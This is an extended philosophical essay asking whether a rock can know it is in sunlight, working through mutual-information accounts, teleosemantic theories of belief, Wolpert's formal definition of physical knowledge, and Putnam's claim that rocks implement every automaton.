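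Alex Flint, a researcher in AI safety, argued that a physical object can carry information about something without knowing anything about it. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* and the posts that followed it, Flint (2021) looked for a test of whether knowledge is accumulating in a region of matter. He imagined a computer with a camera that searches a shipping container for an object and records its position. The mutual information between the computer and the object's position rises, as one would hope of a measure of knowledge. But light from the object also strikes the computer's metal case and disturbs its atoms, so in principle the case could come to carry as much information about the object's position as the memory does. A rock in orbit likewise gathers traces of events on Earth from the light that reaches it. Any rock also has perfect mutual information with itself,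 without knowing anything about itself.

Flint concluded that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information must also be useful and accessible. But it is necessary only for knowledge of facts that could have been otherwise. A theorem holds in every possible world, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce, so a mathematician who has proved it and the rock both have zero mutual information with it.

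Flint tried two ways to narrow which information counts as knowledge. The first was to count only information in a system's digital states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer, but then a video camera that never stops recording would gain far more knowledge than a person who watches the same scene and understands it. The second was to count only information that shapes action. But a ship's crew might map a coastline accurately and then sink before anyone used the map, and he thought it wrong to deny that they had gained knowledge.

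In the comments, a reader called duck_master defended the simpler view that knowledge about the world is mutual information. On this view, the orbiting rock knows about human affairs if we describe it down to its particles, but knows much less if we describe it as an ordinary lump of stone. This is consistent, and it makes explicit that the rock's knowledge depended on the choice of partition from the start. But for arithmetic, the same reader used a different test, whether an agent would answer a question correctly or bet on the right answer. This is a large concession, because it means mutual information does not explain knowledge in general.

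Flint replied that he needed a narrower notion for a practical purpose. If his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might want to switch it off. He would worry less if it had only stored videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build such an understanding. In response, duck_master agreed that having information differs from having it in a form simple enough to act on. Both sides therefore accept the distinction between the computer's memory and its case, and disagree mainly about which of the two should be called "knowledge".

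### Why the rock cannot be mistaken

If knowing requires believing, which some philosophers deny, then the rock doesn't know it is in sunlight, because it has no beliefs. But this explains little if "belief" is as empty a word as it is in Wolpert's "belief operator", or just means the kind of state that knowers have. A useful account has to explain what makes a physical state a belief without assuming a mind that interprets it.

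Dretske tried to distinguish beliefs from signals that merely carry information by the fact that beliefs can be false. A signal cannot carry the information that the rock is in sunlight unless the rock is in sunlight, but someone can believe it is when it isn't. Such errors are hard to explain in terms of causes alone. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If a mental state means whatever causes it, Joan's state means "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also arises for the rock, which is still hot just after sunset. One could call its heat a false report of sunlight or a true report that the rock is or recently was in sunlight, and nothing about the rock favours either description.

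Appealing to a thing's function can settle such questions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Feser (2010) explains Dretske's idea with a doorbell. When a fault makes the bell ring, the ringing still means, in one sense, that somebody has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. But people gave the doorbell this function, so the function cannot explain how people come to mean anything. The same is true of the circuit that tracked Fred's age, because Rosenschein assigned its states their meanings.

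In his early work, Dretske thought that learning could supply a function without a designer. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. That structure then has the function of carrying this information. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure is active without performing its function, and the child has a false belief. In Dretske's later version, as Stich summarises it, an animal has an internal state that indicates some condition. Conditioning connects the state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and this gives it the function of indicating that condition. Since the state also helps to control behaviour, it is a belief or at least a forerunner of one.

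Ruth Millikan put more weight on evolution and on the system that uses a signal. In one of her examples, beavers that sense danger slap the water with their tails, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped the beavers' ancestors survive when there really was danger. A beaver that slaps its tail at a harmless log has misrepresented the situation. The slap doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be worth heeding, so Millikan doesn't need Dretske's probability of 1. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* says that a sign represents something only if it stands between a sender and a receiver that have evolved to work together, and contrasts such signs with natural signs.

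The rock's temperature has none of these kinds of function. Nobody built the rock to register light, no training connected its heat to a response, and natural selection did not give it the capacity to warm up. A lizard that uses a warm rock to find a sunny place is a receiver, but this does not make the rock a sender. So the rock has not failed at anything when it stays hot after sunset. A scientist who used it as a light meter would give it a function, and its heat at dusk would then be a misleading reading. But the rock would still have no beliefs, like the doorbell, whose function is also borrowed.

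Not everyone agrees that error requires a function. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with, misrepresentation is possible because a positive correlation has exceptions. That may explain what a belief is about, once we know it is a belief. But if the same rule applied to every physical state, the rock's heat would represent sunlight and would misrepresent it at dusk. Something else would have to explain why the rule applies to Joan and not to the rock.

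### Objections to learned and evolved functions

Appealing to learning raises the question of what the learner has learned. Suppose the teacher never showed the child an aeroplane, but the child would have called one a bird. One can then argue that the child's brain came to respond to birds or distant aeroplanes, so calling a distant aeroplane a bird is no mistake. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues similarly that Dretske's appeal to learning does not account for the possibility of error. A defender can reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, so the training was aimed at birds. But this reply relies on the teacher's aim, which is itself one of the mental states Dretske wanted to explain.

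Evolved functions can also be interpreted in more than one way. Dretske discussed water-dwelling bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to mud without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but the magnets worked correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske therefore required, for a time, that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems.

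Frogs raise the same problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond these are usually flies. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that triggers the snap means that there is food, because food made snapping worthwhile. Karen Neander held that it means there is something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes respond to those features and not to nutrition. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Others accept that the state's content is partly indeterminate.

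The rival theories disagree about what the frog represents, but they all find some function in the frog and none in the rock, so their dispute has little bearing on the question about the rock. A stronger objection to these theories is that a state's function may not match what the creature sees or wants. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red, and because they enjoy it, they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutants survive and their descendants multiply. Pietroski thinks these kimu see red and want to see it, but on Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of predators, which the kimu may never have noticed.

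### Swampman

The most famous objection concerns a creature with no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and cannot recognise a friend, since he has never met anyone. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and denied that it would have beliefs.

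If Swampman looks out of the window at noon, his brain enters the state that Davidson's would have entered, and he says that it is sunny. If it were raining, he would say so. In Nozick's terms his state tracks the weather as well as anyone's does, and the only doubt is whether it is a belief. But if belief requires a function, and a function requires a history of learning or selection, then in his first moments Swampman has no beliefs and knows nothing, for the same reason that the rock knows nothing. Many people find that incredible, and take it to show that a history can't be what separates knowers from rocks.

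Millikan accepts the conclusion. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she argues that scientists can learn about humans in general by studying a few because humans are copies of earlier humans and natural selection has kept them alike. Swampman is like Davidson, but he has no such connection to anyone else, so the science of human psychology does not cover him. His organs have no purpose either. Nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so she concludes that he thinks "neither truly nor falsely".

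The point about psychology is weak by itself. An alien species would also fall outside human psychology, but under Millikan's theory it could still think if it had evolved. Her case depends on the claim that thinking needs a purpose that only history can give, which the objector denies.

Other replies challenge the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. According to Neander, people assume that something as intricate as Swampman's eye has a function, because in nature such things always do, and they make the same mistake about his thoughts. Another reply compares belief to water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible, and belief without a history may be impossible too. David Papineau allowed that Swampman might have thoughts, but held that the theory describes only what beliefs are in the actual world. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman,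 and Strong Representationalism*, responds that calling Swampman fictitious doesn't help, because one can make the same objection using only real organisms.

The comparison with water is the weakest of these replies. Chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, and the molecule explains how water behaves. Swampman's behaviour has the same immediate explanation as Davidson's, in terms of nerves and muscles, and Davidson's history adds nothing to it. His history explains something else, which is how he came to have a brain that works so well.

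Whether Swampman can come to have beliefs also depends on which kind of history a theory requires. If learning can create functions, he may begin to acquire beliefs as soon as he learns something new, such as where Davidson's neighbour has moved the spare key. He may never acquire any, however long he lives, if only evolution can create functions.

Some philosophers define functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait of an organism has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Swampman's eyes help him avoid traffic, so on Nanay's view they have a function from the start. The rock's heat still has no function, because it does not help the rock survive, and rocks do not reproduce. Nanay's view therefore gives the expected answer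 in both cases, although critics have attacked his theory of functions heavily. It also makes the difference between knowers and rocks depend on what a system can do now rather than on its past. Swampman can do everything that Davidson could, including telling people whether the Sun is out.

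## Knowledge as the ability to answer questions: Wolpert's definition

Wolpert defined knowledge as the ability to answer questions correctly, and he wanted to express this in purely physical terms. The question in someone's mind and the answer they give are both part of the universe, so he could treat each as varying between world-states.

Wolpert's definition came from his earlier work on the limits of prediction. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) compared several ways of finding things out, including observation, prediction and memory, and found that they share a pattern. Someone sets up an apparatus, a computer or their own mind, considers a question of the form "Does this quantity have this value?", and arrives at a yes or no answer. Correlation with the quantity is not enough for observation. If a camera films a tree falling in a forest but encrypts the film in a way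 that a scientist cannot undo, the film depends on the fall, but the scientist has not observed it, because she cannot use the film to answer whether the tree fell.

### Inference devices and weak inference

A variable, written Γ, assigns a value to every world-state. For example, the light at a certain place and time is a variable with the values "sunlit" and "shaded". Wolpert considers only variables that take at least two values across U.

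An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) that each assign a value to every world-state u. The setup function's value, X(u), is how the device is set up in u, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function's value, Y(u), is the device's answer in u, which is 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one world-state.

Let δ_γ(Γ(u)) be 1 if Γ has the value γ in u, and −1 if it does not. This is the correct answer in u to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" The device weakly infers Γ if

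for every value γ of Γ, there is a setup x such that Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)) whenever X(u) = x

So whichever value we ask about, we can set up the device to guarantee a correct answer. The setup usually doesn't determine what that answer will be, because that depends on the world.

Suppose a lander on the Moon carries a light sensor that can be set to one of two questions, "sunlit?" or "shaded?". An operator on Earth selects the question, and the sensor sends back yes or no about the light at time t. With two questions and two states of the light, there are four world-states.

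| World-state | Question (X) | True state (Γ) | Answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunlit? | sunlit | yes |
| 2 | sunlit? | shaded | no |
| 3 | shaded? | sunlit | no |
| 4 | shaded? | shaded | yes |

The sensor weakly infers the light. For the value "sunlit", the setting "sunlit?" works because the sensor correctly answers yes in state 1 and no in state 2. For the value "shaded", the setting "shaded?" works in states 3 and 4. We could count the operator as part of the device, but we don't have to. The 2007 paper includes a version of observation without a scientist, in which the configuration of "inanimate" hardware specifies the question.

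### From inference to physical knowledge

Weak inference is too easy to achieve to count as knowledge. Wolpert describes a device that infers the colour of the sky by only ever ruling colours out. It considers whether the sky is green only when the sky isn't green, whether it is blue only when it isn't blue, and so on, and each time it correctly answers no. This satisfies the definition of weak inference, even though the device never identifies the colour.

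Weak inference also describes what a device can do in general, whereas we know particular facts in particular circumstances. For example, nobody knows that the sky is blue when it is grey. Wolpert therefore defines knowledge over a set of world-states W, such as those in which the sky is blue. A device physically knows that Γ = γ over W if some rule ξ pairs each possible value γ′ of Γ with one of the device's setups so that three clauses hold. Here ξ(γ′) is the set of all world-states in which the device has the setup paired with γ′.

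1. For every value γ′ and every u in ξ(γ′), Y(u) = δ_γ′(Γ(u)).
2. ξ(γ) ∩ W is not empty, and Y(u) = 1 for every u in it.
3. For every value γ′ other than γ, ξ(γ′) ∩ W is not empty, and Y(u) = −1 for every u in it.

Clause 1 is weak inference, which means that each setup always gives the correct answer to its question, both inside and outside W. By clause 2, someone could ask in W whether Γ has the value γ, and the device would answer yes. By clause 3, someone could also ask in W about any other value, and the device would answer no.

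To see whether the light sensor knows that it is in sunlight, let W be the sunlit world-states, {1, 3}, and let ξ pair each value with the setting named after it. Clause 1 holds because all four answers are correct. The only world-state in W with the setting "sunlit?" is 1, where the answer is yes, so clause 2 holds. The only one with the setting "shaded?" is 3, where the answer is no, so clause 3 holds. The sensor therefore knows over {1, 3} that it is sunlit, and by the same reasoning it knows over {2, 4} that it is shaded.

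W has to contain more than one world-state because each world-state contains only one question. In state 1 the operator asks "sunlit?", and the sensor's answer to "shaded?" under the same light appears only in state 3. Whether the sensor knows that it is sunlit therefore depends partly on how it would have answered a question that nobody asked. The knowledge operator also uses world-states other than the actual one, but it uses those that the system cannot tell apart from the actual one, whereas Wolpert's definition uses those in which the fact is the same and the question is different.

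If Γ has a single value throughout W, a device can know only that value. Clause 2 requires the device to answer yes to "Is Γ equal to γ?" in some world-state in W, and clause 1 requires that answer to be correct. But if Γ varies within W, a device can know two contradictory things. For example, suppose someone can turn a lamp on or off and always answers questions about it correctly, and W includes every combination of switch position and question. The setups in which they turn the lamp on satisfy the three clauses for "the lamp is on", and the setups in which they turn it off satisfy them for "the lamp is off", so they know both over W. Wolpert allowed this so that the definition would cover people and machines that know a quantity's value because they control it.

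### Why two temperatures are not enough

A rock described by its temperature alone cannot meet these conditions. In the simplest model, U has only two world-states, sunlit-hot and shaded-cold. Any Y we choose must be yes in one and no in the other.

If Y is yes when the rock is hot, then Y is the correct answer to "sunlit?" in both world-states and the wrong answer to "shaded?" in both. Every setup occurs in at least one world-state, so no setup guarantees a correct answer to "shaded?", however we choose X. If Y is yes when the rock is cold, then Y is always correct for "shaded?" and always wrong for "sunlit?". Either way, the rock does not weakly infer the light, so clause 1 is not met and the rock does not know whether it is in sunlight.

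The sensor succeeds because its answer depends on both the light and the question. In sunlight it answers yes to one question and no to the other, whereas the rock in sunlight is hot whichever question is asked.

Adding more world-states does not help as long as "hot" and "cold" are the only features of the rock that X and Y may use. If X is the same in every world-state, a single setup would have to serve for both questions. If X depends on the temperature, it has two values, and each determines the answer. A corollary in the 2007 paper shows that a device whose setup always determines its answer can infer something only if it has more than two setups. So the rock infers no variable, about the light or anything else. The corollary no longer rules the rock out if we describe the rock in more detail, because we then have more choices for X and Y.

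### The thermometer and logical omniscience

Under the knowledge operator, a system knows everything that follows from what it knows. Wolpert uses a thermometer to show that this isn't always true of physical knowledge. His thermometer can check whether the temperature is exactly 10 °C. We can give it two settings, "Is it 10 °C?" and "Is it something else?", and consider three temperatures.

| Temperature | "Is it 10 °C?" | "Is it something else?" | Correct answer to "Is it above freezing?" |
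|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | yes | no | yes |
| 5 °C | no | yes | yes |
| −5 °C | no | yes | no |

When the temperature is 10 °C, the thermometer knows that it is ten degrees, because both settings always give correct answers and here the first gives yes and the second gives no. But neither setting gives the answers in the last column. The first gives no at 5 °C, which is above freezing, and the second gives the wrong answer at both 10 °C and −5 °C. So the thermometer does not weakly infer whether the temperature is above freezing, and clause 1 fails. It therefore knows that the temperature is ten degrees but not that it is above freezing.

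A person who reads the display can draw the further conclusion, but Wolpert holds that being able to infer a fact is different from physically knowing it. Both facts hold at ten degrees, but under clause 1 a device knows a fact only if it can also recognise when that fact does not hold.

The example also implies that the thermometer is a knower. Wolpert sometimes mentions an agent who uses it, but the thermometer meets all three clauses without an agent, just as the light sensor does. This is awkward for him because he blamed the result about the rock on a definition that ignores the sentience of knowers, and his own definition doesn't mention sentience either. It requires only an ability that he thinks every sentient knower has, and some instruments have it too.

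The definition also doesn't solve Wolpert's own problem of the two huge primes. Physical knowledge depends only on how a variable divides up the world-states, not on how we describe its values. Since each product has only one prime factorisation, "the product" and "the pair of prime factors" divide up the world-states in the same way. Any setup that correctly answers "Is the product 15?" also correctly answers "Are the factors 3 and 5?", so under this definition a device that knows the product still knows the factors.

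This is less absurd than it sounds, because the device only has to say yes or no to factors that someone proposes, which can be checked by multiplication, and does not have to find them itself. But most people would expect someone who knows a number's factors to be able to name them, and this was the point of Wolpert's example. The device may also know that the factors are 3 and 5 without knowing that the smaller one is 3. If it can only compare the product with a given number, it answers no to "Is the product 15?" when the product is 21, although the smaller factor of both 15 and 21 is 3.

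Under Wolpert's definition, no device can know a theorem, because a theorem is true in every world-state and so does not give us a variable with two values. This avoids the earlier model's result that a rock knows every theorem of arithmetic, but it also means that even a mathematician knows none. Wolpert acknowledges that he intends physical knowledge to cover only facts about physical reality, though he suggests that one could adapt it to devices that prove theorems.

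### What the definition costs

A device can know that A and B are both true without knowing that A is true, because it need not know the consequences of what it knows. Suppose a sensor can detect only whether a rock is both sunlit and dusty. When the rock is sunlit but clean, the sensor correctly answers no, so we cannot use that answer to find out whether the rock is sunlit. When the rock is sunlit and dusty, the sensor knows "sunlit and dusty" but not "sunlit", which we would never say of a person.

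Clause 1 also means that a device must never give a wrong answer with the setups concerned, even in situations unlike the present one. Wolpert explains that someone who uses a device usually cannot tell in advance whether the world is in W, so a device that is reliable only there would be little help. But this requirement means that an error in a rare situation can remove knowledge in ordinary ones. If we add a fifth world-state to the sensor's table, in which a rocket lands nearby at night and its glare makes the sensor answer yes to "sunlit?", the sensor no longer knows that it is sunlit at noon on an ordinary day, even if no rocket has ever landed there.

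Nozick's account would disregard the rocket if it were remote enough from what actually happens. Wolpert's definition makes no exception for remote possibilities, so he has to leave such histories out of U from the start. When he describes an agent making an observation, he includes only histories in which the agent is "alive and of sound mind". The textbook account of the walker in sunny San Francisco excluded hallucinations in the same way.

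Wolpert suggests a weaker version of the definition that would let a device that knows A-and-B also know A. When the device answers yes to "Is Γ equal to γ?", it must still be right in every world-state. But its answers about the other values have to be correct only inside W, and outside W it may wrongly answer no. (One subscript in his statement of this must be a slip, because as printed it would require the known fact to be false.)

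This change also brings back much of the logical omniscience that he wanted to avoid. In the example of the thermometer at ten degrees, the setting "Is it 10 °C?" can also answer whether the temperature is above freezing. A yes is always right, because ten degrees is above freezing. The setting "Is it something else?" can answer whether the temperature is at or below freezing. At ten degrees the answer is no, which is also right, and the answers at other temperatures no longer matter. So the thermometer now knows that the temperature is above freezing.

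The same argument works for any yes-or-no fact a device knows and any consequence of it that could have been false. The device may still fail to combine two facts it knows separately, but it knows whatever follows from each alone. The same rule allowed a device to know A-and-B without knowing A and kept the thermometer from knowing that it was above freezing, so Wolpert cannot simply drop the first result and keep the second.

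Wolpert is also less successful with knowledge about knowledge. He argues that whenever a device knows an event, it also knows that it knows it, but the light sensor is a counterexample. By his formula, the event that the sensor knows it is sunlit contains every world-state with one of the setups that ξ uses, which includes all four rows of the table, even the two in which it is dark. This event covers all of U, so it always happens, and no device can know an event that always happens. He overlooks this in his proof, where he treats the event as if it coincided with "sunlit" in all four rows. He says it is unclear how to formulate the rule for negative introspection.

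Wolpert warns that physical knowledge does not fully match the ordinary meaning of the word. He regards it as a stronger form of inference that captures what observation, prediction, memory and control have in common, not as "an accurate entry in an English language dictionary". This is a reasonable defence of his definition when it implies that a sensor knows "sunlit and dusty" but not "sunlit". But Halpern defended the older definition in much the same way, as a technical notion that need not match everyday speech. So Wolpert can't consistently reject the older definition merely because it is odd to say that a rock knows something.

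### What no device can know

The 2007 paper proves that, under this definition, no device can infer every variable. In particular, a device cannot infer its own answer, Y. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" But in any world-state with that setup, the correct answer is no if Y is yes, and yes if Y is no, so Y cannot be correct.

Wolpert uses this to argue against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intellect that knows every force and the position of every particle, and so can foresee the whole future. If such an intellect is part of the universe, there is at least one question about the future that it cannot answer correctly. The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics or the limits of computers. It applies even if a person's computer already has the value to be predicted in its program, because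 the person can still draw the wrong conclusion.

Wolpert proves that for each device there is some variable it does not infer, but he also proves that for any single variable, some device infers it. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* therefore overstates the result in describing it as proof that there are quantities no device in the universe can ascertain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the magazine that the limit from being part of the universe one is predicting "always seemed pretty obvious" to him, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. The theorem gives no reason to think that anything about the light on a rock is impossible for a device to infer.

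A second theorem is that if two devices can be set up independently, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, then at least one of them cannot infer the other's answer. Suppose instead that two such devices, Alice and Bob, could each infer the other's answer. Then Alice would have a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?", which guarantees that her answer is the same as his. Bob would have a setup for "Is Alice's answer no?", which guarantees that his answer is the opposite of hers. Since the setups are independent, both occur in some world-state. Their answers there would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

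This depends heavily on the answers being certain. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. In one of his examples, two independently settable devices infer each other with accuracy as close to 1 as one likes, because the problematic combination of questions is possible but extremely rare. If each device instead has two equally likely setups, and the setups are statistically independent, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both devices could reach 1/2, for example, by always answering one of the two questions correctly and guessing on the other.

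The knowledge operator has no such limits. If a system were in a different state in every world-state, each group in its partition would contain just one world-state. The system would then know every fact, including every fact about itself.

Inference devices are also simpler than they sound, because they need not encode the question they are answering. In the 2007 paper, Wolpert adds a third function, Q, for devices that do encode their question, and calls these devices "self-aware", though the term has nothing to do with consciousness. If two such devices each have a finite list of questions and can give either of two answers to any of them, they cannot both be able to ask about every combination of question and answer that the other might produce. If the first device has ten questions, it can produce twenty combinations, so the second needs at least twenty questions to ask about them all.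 The second can then produce at least forty combinations, but the first has only ten questions.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Computer scientists had linked knowledge to answering before Wolpert did. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi argued that ascribing knowledge from outside is not enough when an agent has to act on what it knows, because the agent must then be able to work it out. They divide an agent's local state into data and an algorithm for working out what the agent knows. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows what the sentence expresses if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know that the sentence is true, which is different from knowing that it is false. "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows.

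Two blackjack players can see the same cards and still differ in algorithmic knowledge, because the more skilled one has a better procedure for deciding whether to draw another card. An eavesdropper with an encrypted message lacks algorithmic knowledge of its contents, because only the holder of the secret key has an algorithm that can decrypt it in a reasonable time.

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state. Halpern and colleagues explain why with two useless procedures, one that always returns "Yes" and one that always returns "No". For any particular sentence, one of them correctly states whether the agent knows it. If the agent only had to be able to run some correct procedure, it would always be able to tell what it knows. Wolpert similarly rules out a light sensor that always answers yes to "sunlit?", because he requires each setting to work in both sunlight and shade, and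 that sensor would be wrong in shade.

An algorithm can still make mistakes. One that always returned "Yes" would give its agent algorithmic knowledge of everything, including falsehoods, so the authors admit that the basic notion is a kind of belief. They call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct, and complete if it never returns "?". If the algorithm is sound, everything the agent algorithmically knows is true. If it is also complete, algorithmic knowledge becomes the same as the older notion, and logical omniscience returns.

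This approach handles Wolpert's two primes better than his own definition. "The product is 15" and "the factors are 3 and 5" are different sentences, so an algorithm can return "Yes" for one and "?" for the other, even though both are true in exactly the same world-states. An agent can also come to know a theorem algorithmically by finding a proof, whereas physical knowledge cannot include theorems. And an agent can answer that it does not know, while an inference device must answer yes or no.

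Wolpert's definition includes the connection between the answer and the facts, whereas Halpern and colleagues have to add soundness as a separate condition. Wolpert also requires a device to answer correctly about the alternatives, so the light sensor has to be right about shade as well. Under Halpern and colleagues' definition, an agent whose sound algorithm returns "Yes" for "it is sunlit" and "?" for "it is not shaded" still algorithmically knows that it is sunlit. Wolpert's theorems about Alice and Bob also rely on treating questions and answers as physical events, so that one device can ask about another's answer. In the 1994 model, sentences are inputs to the algorithm, and the model does not represent anyone asking about them.

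Both definitions require someone to decide how to describe the system. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always obvious which part of an agent's state is the algorithm and which is the data. A decryption key, for instance, could be either. Under Wolpert's definition, someone must decide which physical features of a system to treat as its question and which as its answer.

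## Whether a rock can be described as answering questions

If we describe a rock only as hot or cold, it cannot meet Wolpert's definition of physical knowledge, because it is equally hot whichever question we ask. But a rock has many other features, and we may use any of them, because the definition allows the setup function X and the conclusion function Y to be any functions of the world-state, as long as Y takes both of its values. Once we add one more feature of the lunar rock to the description, Wolpert's definitions let us say that it knows whether it is in sunlight, although he holds that they do not.

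### A rock with the light sensor's table

The small, bare rock at lunar noon is hot in sunlight and cold in shadow. It contains a particular uranium atom that may have decayed by time t. The decay is independent of the light, so all four combinations of atom state and lighting occur. We can treat the atom's state as the question, which is "sunlit?" if the atom has decayed and "shaded?" if it is intact. We then define the answer as yes if the atom has decayed and the rock is hot, or if the atom is intact and the rock is cold, and as no otherwise.

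| World-state | Atom | Temperature | Question (X) | True state (Γ) | Answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decayed | hot | sunlit? | sunlit | yes |
| 2 | decayed | cold | sunlit? | shaded | no |
| 3 | intact | hot | shaded? | sunlit | no |
| 4 | intact | cold | shaded? | shaded | yes |

This table matches the light sensor's row for row if the columns for the atom and the temperature are removed. All four answers are correct, so the rock weakly infers the light. In the sunlit world-states, {1, 3}, the answer to "sunlit?" is yes and the answer to "shaded?" is no, which satisfies the other two clauses. The rock therefore physically knows over {1, 3} that it is sunlit, and over {2, 4} that it is shaded. This construction follows from Wolpert's definitions, although it does not appear in his paper.

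The rule for the answer is a multiplication. Let A be 1 if the atom has decayed and −1 if it is intact, and let T be 1 if the rock is hot and −1 if it is cold. Then

Y = A × T

The answer copies the temperature when A is 1, which is right for "sunlit?", and reverses it when A is −1, which is right for "shaded?". The formula works for any yes-or-no fact that some feature of an object tracks, with any independent two-valued feature in place of A. That feature must be independent because clause 3 requires a sunlit world-state in which the question is "shaded?", and there would be none if the atom always decayed in sunlight. It doesn't have to belong to the rock, and could be a coin toss in Lisbon, because the definition doesn't require X and Y to belong to the same object.

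The reverse also holds. If a device physically knows a yes-or-no fact, then its question and answer together determine whether the fact holds, just as the temperature did under the older definition. In the rock's case, neither is enough alone, because each question and each answer occurs once in sunlight and once in shade. If the four world-states are equally likely, the answer alone carries no information about the light, while the question and answer together carry one bit. The answering requirement is therefore itself a pattern of correlation, with one more variable than before. It excludes very little, because almost any object has a spare feature that can supply this variable.

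Wolpert's opening example includes much more than this pattern. An agent who is alive and of sound mind considers a question, observes something, uses the observation to answer, and believes the answer is correct. These conditions describe the world-states in the example, but the definition of an inference device keeps only the two functions. Wolpert acknowledges that the result is permissive. A setup can count as answering one question even if we would naturally take it to pose another, so "the device receives credit even if it gets the right answer by accident". He adds that a full account of observation or prediction would arguably need further structure, and leaves most of it to later research. Physical knowledge adds some of that structure, but it still lets us pair any question with any setup. A third function that encodes the question, like the one he gives his "self-aware" devices,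 would not help if we could choose that function freely too, because the uranium atom could serve for both.

### A camera that infers sleepiness

Flint, who had looked for a test of whether knowledge is accumulating in a region of matter, found the same weakness when he reviewed Wolpert's paper. He imagined a video camera in his house that keeps only the last ten seconds of footage, and he measured his sleepiness on a scale from 0 to 255. The brightness of the top left pixel at noon is on the same scale, so it can serve as the question. A brightness of 40, for example, means "Is his sleepiness 40?" If someone outside has a program that estimates his sleepiness perfectly from a picture, the answer can be defined as yes when the estimate equals the pixel's brightness, and no otherwise. The camera then weakly infers how sleepy he is, although it only stores pictures.

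Physical knowledge is no harder to get. If every brightness can occur at every level of sleepiness, the camera meets all three clauses.

A readout is the rule by which an observer translates a system's physical state into a question or an answer. In Flint's example, the readout itself contains the program that can recognise a sleepy face. He pointed out that this program is what we would look for if we wanted to find out whether the camera understood anything about him.

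Flint concluded from this that any definition of knowledge must be sensitive to computation. A machine that turns raw footage into a model of the person in it only performs computation and gains no information, yet many people would say that it has come to know something. Weak inference is not sensitive to computation, since the observer can always move the missing computation into the readout.

He considered this a minor criticism of Wolpert, whose main results are about what no device can infer. A system that cannot meet a permissive condition cannot meet a stricter one, so those results still hold. A permissive condition is a problem only for someone who wants to say which things do know something, as Wolpert does when he denies that the rock knows.

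### Rocks, walls and computer programs

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about computation. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to a 1988 book that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

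Putnam takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and an object that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the object slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. We can call its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, and define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The object then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can match any other automaton of this kind by grouping the states differently.

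If having a mind were a matter of running the right program, a rock would therefore have a mind. Putnam concluded that this view of the mind, which he had earlier defended, is false. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which builds on his argument, treats Putnam's book as his public repudiation of the view.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches the automaton on only one run. To implement an automaton, a system must move from each state to the right next state even if conditions differ a little, including from states it never visits on that run. Putnam's rock fails this test because slightly different radiation would have sent it into a different state.

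But Chalmers also finds that the test is easy to pass for automata without inputs. An object passes if it contains a clock and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. Marks on a rock would count as a dial. Some odd results remain even for automata with inputs. If a machine that always prints 0 is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that works out whether each input is a prime number and then prints 0 either way.

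He therefore turns to automata whose states have several parts. Each part occupies its own region of the object, and its next state depends on the other parts. An arbitrary object could imitate this structure only if every part stored the states of all the others at every step. With three parts, the object would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

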